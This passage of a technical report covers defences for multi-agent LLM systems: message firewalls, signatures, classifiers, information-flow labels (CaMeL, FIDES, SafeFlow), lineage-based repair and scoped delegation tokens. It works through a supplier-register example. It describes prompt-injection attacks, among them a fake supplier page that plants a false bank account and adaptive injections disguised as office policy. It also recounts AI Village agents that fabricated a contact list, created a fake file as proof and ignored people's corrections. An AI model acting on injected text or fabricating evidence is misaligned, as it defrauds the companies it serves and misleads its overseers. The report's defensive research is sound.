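- Under singular governance, the register's case, the company can change any message format by itself.
- Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. A shared format for invoices would need their agreement.
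- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and the company may know nothing about the agent that contacts it.

The framework identifies who can act on each risk. Each tier adds risks to those of the tier before it, and more of the controls depend on other organisations or public infrastructure. The framework covers a selection of risks and is not meant to be complete.

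A company can convert messages from outside agents into a fixed format when they arrive. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, built a converter for assistants that deal with outside agents, such as a travel company's agent. A language model turns each incoming message into a set of fields. Ordinary code then removes anything a specification doesn't allow and replaces names with placeholders such as "hotel_1". When the assistant replies, code restores the real names for the outside agent.

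The format has no field for an urgent sales pitch, so the assistant receives the price and the cancellation policy without the pressure to book today. The attacker can still trick the converting model into entering a false price, and the code will accept it if it has the right form.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested 864 attacks in travel, real estate and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the success rate of attempts to manipulate its behaviour fell from 60% to 3%. A second firewall reduced the detail in outgoing personal data, for instance by replacing a home address with "the Paris area", and the success rate of privacy attacks fell from 84% to 10%. The assistants completed their tasks about as well as before, and sometimes better. The researchers acknowledge that the approach needs a narrow subject. A search assistant, for example, has to read web pages written in ordinary language.

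### What a signature proves

Companies can also have their agents sign messages. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a short code, called a signature, from the message, and the recipient's software checks it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows which key signed the message and that not even one character has changed since.

A signature doesn't show that a message's content is safe. If the Collector copies a planted instruction into its message, its software signs that message like any other. Signing can even make the instruction look more trustworthy to the Checker. An attacker who gets the key can sign anything. Safin and colleagues simulated this with a compromised Validator that produced valid approval tokens.

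Within one system, the software that delivers messages can identify the sender without relying on the agent. In L3M, the tool for sending a message has no "from" field. The software adds the sender and the time, so an agent can't claim to be another agent. Each message is also a single line, which prevents an agent from writing text that looks like a second message from someone else.

### Four defences in a six-agent system

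*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, measured signing and filtering alongside two other defences. Its test system had an orchestrator and five specialist agents that retrieved financial filings, ran calculations, analysed the results, checked them against regulations and wrote the output. The researchers tested 14 types of attack, with 50 texts each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest attack success rate among the three models.

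They tested these defences:

- Signed messages, with a record of which agents had contributed to each one.
- Boundary checks on everything that enters or leaves an agent. These combine a required format, a length limit and a classifier, a small model that looks for instructions.
- Permissions that limit each agent to the tools its role needs.
- Monitoring for unusual patterns, such as a message to an unexpected recipient.

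The table shows attack success rates in percent. The last column, calculated for this report, averages the category rates so that all 14 attack types count equally.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Manipulating the orchestrator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 | 31.2 |
| Signed messages | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 | 21.0 |
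| Boundary checks | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 | 18.1 |
| Limited tools | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 | 26.1 |
| Monitoring | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 | 21.7 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The paper reports that the four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but its category figures average 3.2%. Either way, the combination did far better than any single defence, because each one alone left at least one category of attack almost unaffected. Limiting agents' tools lowered the average least, but the paper reports that it stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role.

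Two results are difficult to explain. The first is that signing almost eliminated attacks through messages between agents, even though an agent that has adopted a planted instruction can sign its messages with its own key. The supposed explanation, that an attacker can't forge a signature for injected instructions, doesn't cover this case. The improvement may have come from the record of contributors, or from test messages that didn't pass through an agent's normal software. The second is that boundary checks inspected every message between agents but didn't reduce those attacks at all. Until someone repeats the experiment, the company shouldn't expect signatures to stop 91% of the injections that one of its agents passes to another.

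### Filters and attackers who adapt

The researchers in that study revised their attack texts to get past instructions in the agents' prompts, but then tested the four defences against a fixed set of texts. A real attacker could study the defences and keep trying.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their programs wrote an attack, measured how well it worked and repeatedly revised it, while more than 500 people competed to find attacks by hand. Attack success rates for most of the defences had originally been reported as near zero, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

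Four of the 12 were filters that try to detect malicious text. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. The attacking program could see each filter's confidence score, which a fraudster sending invoices would not normally see. But three of the four filters were not proprietary, so a fraudster could practise on a private copy of one of them before sending anything.

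Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office rules. In one, a supposed new company policy required every rescheduled meeting to be logged by deleting a temporary file. A filter strict enough to block that sentence would also block many genuine messages. Even the classifier in the ICML study wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in the paper's example workflow, about 30% of harmless runs would trigger at least one false alarm.

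Nasr and colleagues found that adding more filters did not solve the problem, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Such attacks would include many of the planted instructions that surveys have found on the public web.

Researchers in 2026 have responded by relying less on detection. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* cites a review in which adaptive attacks beat leading defences more than 85% of the time, and argues for controls that an attacker can't change through wording, such as limits on tools. Its boundary checks still include a classifier, and it accepts that adaptive attackers may do better than its results suggest. L3M also cleans tool output and marks it as untrusted, but Eisenach and colleagues don't claim that this provides protection. They assume the attacker has already taken control of the model, and design the permissions to limit what the model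 can do next.

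## Labelling data by origin, and undoing bad records

A typed message can still carry a false account number to the Writer, because 29694417 looks like any other valid number. Software around the agents can distinguish it from the genuine one by recording where each number came from, keeping that record attached to the number, and checking it before the Writer changes anything.

This technique, called information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. Its basic tool is the origin label, or taint, which records where a piece of data came from and how far it may be trusted.

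### Labels for trust and secrecy

A trust label records whether an outsider could have influenced a value, and a secrecy label records who may see it. For example, a payments database is trusted and secret, while a stranger's website is untrusted and public. *SPA* (2026) traces the labels to two older security models. Bell–LaPadula, the source of secrecy labels, forbids secret data from flowing to anyone without permission to receive it. Biba, the source of trust labels, forbids untrusted data from influencing actions that need trusted input.

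When a program or a model combines several values, the result inherits the most restrictive label among them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this combination as a join:

$$\ell(\text{result}) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \ell(x_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n)$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the label of value $x$. With two levels of trust, a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. A secrecy label can be a list of permitted readers, and the result may then go only to people on every input's list. If accounts staff and buyers may read an invoice, and accounts staff and auditors may read the payment history, only accounts staff may read a summary of both.

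A policy engine, which is ordinary code outside the model, then compares labels with proposed actions. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- A consequential action, such as changing a record, may go ahead only if the choice of action and all its inputs are trusted.
- Data may leave through a channel, such as an email, only if everyone who receives it is a permitted reader.

If the data had kept its labels through the handoffs, the secrecy rule would have stopped the email in the OMNI-LEAK attack, because the attacker was not a permitted reader.

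### Following an account number to the Writer

Suppose an employee asks the pipeline to refresh the record of supplier 3107, Halden Paper. The Collector finds a fake Halden Paper web page, which the software registers as document 12. The table shows what happens to the account number from there.

| Step | Data | Inputs | Trust label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Collector opens the page | Text of document 12 | An outside website | Untrusted |
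| The Collector writes a summary | Supplier 3107, account 29694417 | Document 12 | Untrusted |
| Code looks up the registration number on file | Registry entry | Company registry | Trusted |
| The Checker compares them | "Approved" | Summary and registry entry | Untrusted |
| The Writer proposes a change | Replace 48772086 with 29694417 | Summary and approval | Untrusted |

The policy engine refuses the change because the new account number is untrusted. The Checker's approval doesn't override this. The approval is a single word and contains nothing from the fake page, but the Checker read the summary before writing it, so planted text could have influenced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, notes more generally that unsafe behaviour can arise from influence as well as from content.

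An untrusted label means that the number came from a source outside the company's control, not that the number is false. Halden Paper's real website would get the same label.

The software has to copy the label from step to step, because the agents can't be relied on to do it. If the label were a field in the Collector's message, a hijacked Collector could set it to "trusted", and an uncompromised one could leave it out by mistake. The software can't determine which words in a context window influenced a model's output, so it gives the output the most restrictive label of anything the model read. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps both the tracking and the final check in code that the agent can't influence, so they work the same way however badly the agent has misunderstood its task.

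Labels are easiest to lose at a handoff between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this loss "boundary laundering". In their attack on three CaMeL agents, the orchestrator's software had marked a summary as untrusted, but the notification agent's software treated the entire incoming request as trusted. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions from a planning model that has never read untrusted text and labelled values that the receiving planning model can't read. This cut the attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.0%. It also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

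In the register, the Writer would receive an instruction to store value A for supplier 3107, while A itself and its label would arrive through a separate channel. The database also has to keep the label next to the account field. Otherwise, an agent that reads the record next month will treat the stranger's text as the company's own data.

### CaMeL: labels inside a program

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) combines these labels with the two models described earlier, a planning model that writes a program and a quarantined reader without tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains why the two models aren't enough on their own. In his example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the reader has to find Bob's email address in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make the reader return the attacker's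 address instead. The program then sends the document to the attacker, even though every step in it is correct.

CaMeL addresses this with its own interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line. For the register, the program might be:

```
page = open_document(12)
account = ask_reader("Which account is listed?", page)
update_account(supplier=3107, new_account=account)
```

1. The interpreter opens the document and labels `page` with its source and permitted readers.
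2. The quarantined reader finds an account number in the page. The interpreter stores it as `account`, which inherits the label of `page`.
3. Before running the last line, the interpreter calls a policy, an ordinary Python function that receives the tool's name, its inputs and their labels. The policy for `update_account` requires a trusted account number, so it refuses the call or asks an employee.

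Text on the page can change the value of `account`, but it can't add a fourth line. CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, which authorise access, they only describe a value and leave the decision to a policy.

Protection against false values depends entirely on those policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that CaMeL does not check data flow without them. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without policies, so their 0.0% result applies to planted instructions but would not apply to a false account number.

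CaMeL's designers say that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Two papers that propose rival systems have since tested CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *Kairos* (2026) tested CaMeL with its policies turned on and measured an attack success rate of 0.4%, with 37.0% of tasks completed while under attack. Both research teams had an interest in showing CaMeL's weaknesses, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt the code to its own test setup. Even so, both found that CaMeL stopped almost every attack but failed to complete most tasks.

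Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison worries about this burden, although he calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't simply add more AI.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the entire program before any of it runs. Their software translates the program into a diagram of every state it could reach, marks which values are tainted, and uses a model checker, a tool that examines all possible paths, to look for violations. A rule for the register could be:

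$$\text{Always}\big(\text{update account} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{account tainted}\big)$$

The rules can also require steps to happen in order, such as a phone confirmation before any account change. CaMeL alone would detect a missing confirmation only at the program's last line, after all the earlier model calls had run. CaMeLoT detects it before the program runs and returns the path that breaks the rule, which the planning model can use to repair the program. CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values can still be checked only while the program runs.

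### FIDES: keeping the planner's context clean

CaMeL's planning model writes its program without seeing any results. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time, as ordinary agents do. To make this safe, it gives the planner's context window a label of its own and tries to keep that label trusted:

1. The context starts as trusted, because it contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request.
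2. A tool returns a result with a label on each field.
3. If a field is less trusted than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner sees the trusted fields directly.
4. The planner can pass variables to other tools, or have a quarantined model extract something from them into a new variable.
5. If the planner needs to see what a variable holds, it can open it, but the context then takes on the variable's label.
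6. Before each tool call, code checks the labels of the call and its inputs against the policy.

The FIDES algorithm published by Costa and colleagues puts the policy check in the loop around the model, but *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* claims that FIDES leaves enforcement to the model.

The planner often needs only a small fact to decide what to do next, such as whether an invoice requests a new account. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record that restriction in the label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer while rejecting untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their main tests because few of the tasks needed it, so those tests don't measure its effect.

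Without policy checks, 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either planner. The benchmark's automatic scoring still counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers examined them by hand and rejected them.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks that planners using GPT-4o completed without an attack.

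| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that, with security checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic planner (an average of 50.0% against 41.9%). The unprotected planner averaged 84.3%, so security reduced task completion by about 34 percentage points. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic planner grew to 16%.

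The drop in banking matters most for the register. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy correctly blocks the payment. An agent that pays whatever an invoice requests does the same kind of work.

The tests also don't cover the main threat to the register. The policies that Costa and colleagues used required the decision to call a tool to be trusted, but not the tool's inputs. An employee's request to refresh Halden Paper's record is trusted, so the Writer could have stored the account number 29694417 under those policies. The company would need a stricter rule, which FIDES supports, requiring the account number itself to be trusted.

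Another weakness is that the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. A company has to label its data before it knows where an attack will come from, and a mistaken "trusted" label on one field could let an attack through. *APPA* (2026) lets developers label their tools gradually. It keeps track of sources that have no label yet, and any check that passes with partial labels would also pass once the labels were complete.

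FIDES can be expensive to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compared it with CaMeL on 17 tasks that involved operating a desktop computer. CaMeL used about 3.0 million input tokens and cost $5.40, while FIDES used 51.7 million and cost $76.07. Costa and colleagues say they hadn't optimised FIDES, which calls a model again for each question about a variable.

### SafeFlow: holding an action until the path is known

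Some harmful tasks consist entirely of reasonable steps, as in Hagag and colleagues' tests of divided tasks. For example, one agent might read the payments database, another might format the accounts as a list, and a third might email the list to an outside address.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws a graph of the workflow, with a node for each task, message and tool call. The system copies labels along the graph's arrows and holds every irreversible action until it has checked the whole path.

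The seven labels describe risks as well as origins. Two mark protected sources: sensitive data and credentials. Four mark dangerous actions: sending data outside, running privileged commands, running code and making destructive changes. The last marks content meant to override the system's instructions. In the example, the "sensitive data" label passes from the database to the email, and a written rule blocks any path from sensitive data to an outside recipient.

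Part of this process depends on a model:

| Step | What it does | What performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Labels the original request | Keyword rules, tool data and a model |
| Planning | Divides the request into subtasks | A model |
| Propagation | Builds the graph and copies the labels | Code |
| Reconstruction | Gathers the evidence relevant to each node | A model |
| Holding | Runs low-risk actions and holds irreversible ones | Code |
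| Validation | Applies the rules to the whole path | Code |

Code always makes the same decision from the same records, but the model may produce different records from one run to the next. If the model fails to attach a label, that label can't be passed on with the data. Because the model can't remove labels or release actions, failing to attach a label is the main way it can let an attack through.

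Dai and colleagues tested 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks. The average attack success rate was 69.3% without a defence, 12.7% with theirs, and 27.5% with the best of three other defences. When they disguised the requests with four known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to accept a request it would normally refuse, the success rate against their defence rose to 19.1–32.3%. Copying only three of the seven labels between agents raised the average rate from 12.7% to 22.8%, which suggests that much of the protection comes from the labels.

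SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. The completion rate for harmless tasks fell from about 95% to 91%, and the false alarm rate rose from about 1% to 6%. The paper doesn't separately report the added time for harmless workflows, which would account for nearly all of the total delay at a company.

The researchers also tried to evade SafeFlow by hiding the evidence for labels, splitting the harm across agents, and disguising tools or recipients. These attacks succeeded 20.9% to 24.5% of the time. All three methods were fixed, so adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues might succeed more often.

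SafeFlow's default rules offer little protection against the fake web page. They allow a destructive change if the task needs it and the target is authorised. An employee asked for an update to Halden Paper's record, so replacing 48772086 would probably meet both conditions. An extended set of 14 labels reduced the average attack success rate to 8.9%. One of these labels covers financial transfers and requires a validated target account, but the company would have to add a similar rule for changes to stored accounts.

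### When everything becomes untrusted

The main objection to origin labels is that they spread until every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion.

Suppose 5% of supplier records contain an untrusted field, and an agent summarises 50 records chosen at random. The summary is trusted only if all 50 records are, which has a probability of $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. The other 92% of summaries are untrusted, and so is anything another agent derives from them. In the FIDES tests, turning checks on reduced the basic planner's completion rate for Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%, because one untrusted message restricted everything the planner did afterwards.

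Labelling data in smaller pieces slows the spread of untrusted labels. If the software labels each field separately and hides the untrusted ones in variables, a stranger's delivery note doesn't affect the label on the supplier's registration number. Using a fresh context window for each invoice stops one document from tainting the next. Costa and colleagues also describe earlier work that looks for the few messages that influenced a model's answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone, so that the new answer needs only their labels.

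*Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a system that likewise regenerates work affected by tainted messages instead of rejecting it. The system completed 1,607 of 2,240 tasks securely while under attack, with no recorded attack successes. The undefended baseline completed only 9 of 120 harmless tasks securely, so comparing the system with it gives little indication of how much the defence reduces task completion.

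None of these methods lets the Writer store a new account number, because every new number has to come from outside. To allow this, the company needs an explicit rule for endorsement, which means raising the trust level of data after a check. The corresponding exception for secrecy is declassification, which permits a specified release of private data.

An endorsement rule for the register could state that a new account number becomes trusted if an employee phones the supplier on the phone number already on file, and the account number she hears and types in matches the new one. The rule should cover only that account number, for that supplier and purpose. It shouldn't make the rest of document 12 trusted.

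*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines endorsement precisely enough to test, and two of its conditions are useful here. First, raising a value's trust never lowers its secrecy, so a confirmed account number is still private. Second, endorsement has no effect if untrusted data caused it to run. If text on the fake page leads the Checker to call a tool named "mark as confirmed", the number stays untrusted. The employee's form can raise the number's trust because the page has no influence over whether she submits it.

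Endorsement changes a value's label but not the value itself, so it is only as reliable as the check behind it. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document's label if a prompt-injection classifier finds nothing suspicious, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. This would be the wrong check for the register, because the fake page may contain no instructions. A perfect classifier would then pass it, and the company would pay the fraudster.

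People who are asked to check too often start approving blindly again. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which the agent takes the labels into account when planning, and so asks for fewer approvals without completing fewer tasks. In the register, most invoices repeat the account number on file, so code can compare the two numbers and request a phone call only when they differ.

### Finding and undoing what a bad source changed

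Suppose the employee mistakenly phones the number on the fake page instead of the one on file, and the person who answers confirms 29694417. The software raises the label, the Writer stores the account, and Halden Paper complains two weeks later that its payment never arrived.

The records that the policy engine used can now help with the repair. A trust label alone isn't enough, because it only says that some value was untrusted. The software must also have given each item an identifier and listed the items it came from. This history is called data lineage. The log might contain:

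| Entry | Content | Inputs | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Fake web page | None | Mark as poisoned |
| 31 | Collector's summary with 29694417 | 12 | Discard |
| 32 | Employee's phone confirmation | 31, and a phone number from 12 | Discard |
| 33 | Halden Paper's account, version 8 | 31, 32 | Restore version 7 |
| 34 | Cash forecast | 33 and 180 other records | Run again |
| 35 | Payment file | 33 and other accounts | Contact the bank |
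| 36 | Another supplier's account | 14 | Keep |

The repair has four steps:

1. Find every entry derived from document 12 by following the inputs forwards. This finds entries 31 to 35.
2. Restore the last version of each stored value that doesn't depend on document 12. For the account, that is 48772086.
3. Run the remaining work again without the poisoned source. The cash forecast also used 180 good records, so deleting it would lose useful work.
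4. List the effects outside the database. Restoring the account doesn't bring back money that has already left.

Unlike an input's reach, lineage covers only what the input may actually have influenced in a particular run.

Entry 32 shows why the log should include the evidence for each endorsement. If the log recorded only that an employee had confirmed the account, the confirmation would look independent of the fake page. With the phone number listed as an input, the company can see that the account and its confirmation came from the same source, and can search for other confirmations that used that number.

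The company should restore individual fields, not whole records. If a buyer corrected Halden Paper's delivery address after version 8, restoring the whole record to version 7 would also undo that correction.

Lineage can also include too much. If the Collector processed 40 documents in one context window, the software can't determine which ones influenced each summary. It may have to treat every summary written after the Collector read document 12 as suspect, even though up to 39 of them are unrelated to Halden Paper. With a separate context window for each document, only one summary is suspect.

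The agents' memories need the same treatment as the database. If the Collector saved 29694417 as Halden Paper's account, it could propose the same change again. Reid and colleagues recommend checkpoints during long tasks, so that a company can return the agents to their last known good state.

### Why separate logs for each agent fail

Many systems keep a separate log for each agent. In the register example, the Collector's log would list document 12 and the summary it sent. The Checker's log would list an incoming summary and an approval, and the Writer's log would list an approved change. A search for document 12 would find only the Collector's entries. An investigator would have to match the other agents' entries by time and wording, which gets difficult when an agent paraphrases a message or handles several suppliers at once.

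Reid and colleagues identify this as a basic difficulty of multi-agent systems, because the information needed to reconstruct an event is spread over several agents' contexts. They recommend keeping one record of the whole chain of execution, including messages, intermediate results and changes of state. Each running copy of an agent should have its own identifier, since otherwise the record can't distinguish between three Collectors that share a name. They also suggest logging both the message and what each agent inferred from it, to show where an invented detail first appeared.

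SafeFlow's tests suggest that a shared record helps to trace harmful workflows. When its model could see only the evidence at one point in the workflow, it reconstructed the path from the protected source to the dangerous action in 63.5% of harmful workflows. When it could also see all the earlier evidence, the figure rose to 89.2%. Dai and colleagues also describe a failure in which the log contained a sensitive read and a later email but no link between them, so the validator treated them as unrelated. These tests measured detection, but an investigator looking for affected records needs the same links.

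*APPA* keeps a single event log for a whole tree of agents but labels each agent's data separately, so all the agents can share one history without making one another's data untrusted. The log is append-only, so software can add entries but never change or delete them. The software around the agents should write the log, for the same reason that it copies the labels. The log will contain account numbers and other private data, so it needs secrecy labels too.

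The company can't always identify one culprit, even from a complete log. Reid and colleagues note that the decisive step may be hard to recognise, or may not exist because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. The company can still repair the register by following each entry's inputs, without deciding which agent was at fault.

They also describe a case in which a missing origin label let an error persist. In 2025, several agents in AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. When it asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a name that suggested an exported mailing list. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them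 that it didn't exist. A label showing which agent had created the file, and from what source, would have distinguished it from a genuine export.

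## Passing permissions down a chain of agents

Origin labels track where a value came from, but the software also has to track whose authority an agent is using. In the ServiceNow attack, the agents leaked a restricted ticket because they ran with an administrator's permissions, although the instruction came from a user who had almost none.

### Who, for whom, and what now

Suppose a finance manager asks the pipeline to refresh Halden Paper's record. When the Collector tries to open an invoice, the software has to answer three questions:

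| Question | Answer for this request | When the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | Collector, copy 58 | With each running copy |
| On whose behalf is it acting? | The finance manager | With each session |
| What may it do now? | Open Halden Paper's invoices until 10:15 | With each task |

Even if copy 58 proves its identity, it may still have no right to change an account. The finance manager's permission to change accounts shouldn't automatically pass to every agent working for her.

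The simplest setup ignores all three questions and gives every agent the same database login, called a shared service account. That login needs every permission that any of the agents needs:

$$P_{\text{shared}} = P(\text{Collector}) \cup P(\text{Checker}) \cup P(\text{Writer})$$

A hijacked Collector could then change accounts as easily as the Writer can. The database log would list the same name for every change, so an investigator couldn't tell which agent made which change. If the company disabled the login because it suspected the Collector, the Writer would stop working too.

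Giving the agents the finance manager's password is no better, because the log would attribute their changes to her. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that shared credentials leave gaps in accountability, particularly in financial transactions, where a company may later have to prove who did what. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

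### A token passed on unchanged

Separate identities don't help much if the agents all share the same token. A token is data that software sends with a request to prove it has permission. Most are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them.

Suppose the finance manager's login produces a bearer token that covers everything she may do, and the orchestrator forwards this token to the Collector so that the Collector can open invoices. The database would also accept the token if the Collector requested a change of account. If the token ended up in a log or a message, an outsider could copy and use it too.

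Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, simulated an attacker controlling a sub-agent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The attacker could take all 8,100 with an unchanged bearer token, but an average of only 1.5 across 2,000 random scenarios when the token covered just the sub-agent's task. The setup explains the size of this gap, since the original token covered everything and the tasks were tiny. The more useful result is that the number of actions a narrowed token allows depends on the size of the task, while the number an unchanged token allows grows with the company.

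### The rule of shrinking authority

An agent should have only the permissions that its user, its parent, its role and its task all allow. The parent is the agent or program that gave it the task. Written as sets, the agent's effective scope is the intersection of all four:

$$S_{\text{agent}} = S_{\text{user}} \cap S_{\text{parent}} \cap S_{\text{role}} \cap S_{\text{task}}$$

In the finance manager's session, the orchestrator asks the Collector to find Halden Paper's current details:

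| Action | Finance manager | Orchestrator | Collector's role | This task | Collector may do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Halden Paper's invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open other suppliers' invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change Halden Paper's account | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Approve a payment run | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The Collector gets no write access, although the finance manager who started the session has it. If a buyer without permission to change accounts had started the session, the Writer couldn't change them either, even though that is its role.

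Although the parent's scope already lies within the user's, checking the user's scope as well catches changes made after the parent's token was issued. If the company withdraws the finance manager's access at 10:05, a fresh check against her current rights stops her agents at once, even though the parent's older token still grants access.

Permissions have to follow the path of delegation, which is not always the path of the data. If they followed the records down the fixed chain, the Writer would inherit its permissions from the Collector, which can't change anything, so the Writer could never do its job. The program that runs the chain is the parent of all three agents and must hold every permission that any of them needs. That makes it the most damaging component to hijack, which is a good reason to use ordinary code for it instead of a model.

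### How tokens carry these limits

#### Short-lived tokens

A token that expires soon after the task ends is of little use to a thief. If the Collector's job takes two minutes and its token lasts five, somebody who copies the token as the job ends has three minutes to use it. NIST contrasts such tokens with API keys, long-lived strings that often give broad access to a service and that developers tend to leave in configuration files and logs.

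The issuer can also tie a token to a secret key that only the agent's software holds, so a stolen token won't work without the key. Neither measure stops a prompt injection, because the hijacked agent uses its own token while it is still valid.

#### Token exchange

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account without the user's password. One of its extensions, token exchange, lets an agent trade one token for another:

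1. The Collector's software sends the orchestrator's token and its own credentials to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens. It asks for permission to open Halden Paper's invoices.
2. The server checks whether the Collector may act for the finance manager. The orchestrator's token can include a "may act" field that restricts who may do so.
3. The server issues a new token and leaves the old one unchanged.

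The new token might contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | Finance manager |
| Actor | Collector 58, with orchestrator 12 recorded as the previous actor |
| Audience | The invoice store, the only service that should accept the token |
| Scope | Read invoices from supplier 3107 |
| Expiry | 10:15 |

The subject and actor fields are the on-behalf-of claims. They let the invoice store log that the Collector opened the file for the finance manager, rather than that she opened it herself.

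Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that recording a chain of delegation does not by itself narrow the permissions passed down it. Token exchange doesn't require the Collector's scope to be smaller than the orchestrator's. An authorization server could issue tokens that record every delegation correctly but carry the finance manager's full permissions at every step, so the company has to program the intersection rule itself.

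#### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every handoff. With the Macaroon and Biscuit token formats, a holder can add restrictions to a token without that call but cannot remove any.

A macaroon does this with a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key and a text into a code that nobody can compute without the key. The issuer has a secret key $K$ and creates the first code from the token's identifier. Each new restriction $c_i$ produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

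$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{id}), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

Suppose the orchestrator's token has the restriction "supplier 3107 only" and the code $s_1$. The orchestrator's software adds "read invoices only", computes $s_2$, and gives the Collector the identifier, both restrictions and $s_2$. To remove the second restriction, the Collector would need $s_1$, which it can't work out from $s_2$. The issuer checks the token by recomputing the codes from $K$.

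An agent holding one of these tokens can't widen its permissions, but it doesn't have to narrow them for the next agent. A hijacked orchestrator could pass on its own token unchanged. The software around the agent should therefore add the restrictions, regardless of the model's output. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) reports that no major identity provider supported either format natively as of March, which is a practical obstacle to using them. Kolhe works for Okta, one of those providers.

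### What MCP and A2A require

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's July revision, bases its rules on OAuth. They cover tool servers that agents reach over the web:

- The agent's software must name the tool server for which it wants a token, and should request only the scopes it needs.
- A tool server must reject any token that the authorization server didn't issue for it.
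- A tool server must not forward an agent's token to another service. If it needs one, it has to get a separate token.

The last rule, from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), forbids passing on an unchanged token, at least between a tool server and the services behind it. But authorization is optional in MCP, so a tool server can omit all these checks and still comply. This partly supports Syed's complaint that the protocol sets no binding security requirements.

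Another rule works against shrinking authority. If an agent attempts an action outside its scope, the server should refuse and list the scopes that the action requires. The agent's software should then request a token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones:

$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} \cup S_{\text{required}}$$

Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that long tasks may need more permissions as new information arrives, and that keeping the old scopes supports them. In the register, though, if a planted instruction got the Collector to try the database tool, the attempt could trigger a request for write access. The authorization server should refuse, because writing isn't in the Collector's role. If the server asks the finance manager instead, she may approve out of habit, which NIST calls consent fatigue.

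Actual deployments are often less secure than the rules require. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet. More than 40% offered tools without any authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers the researchers tested had at least one flaw.

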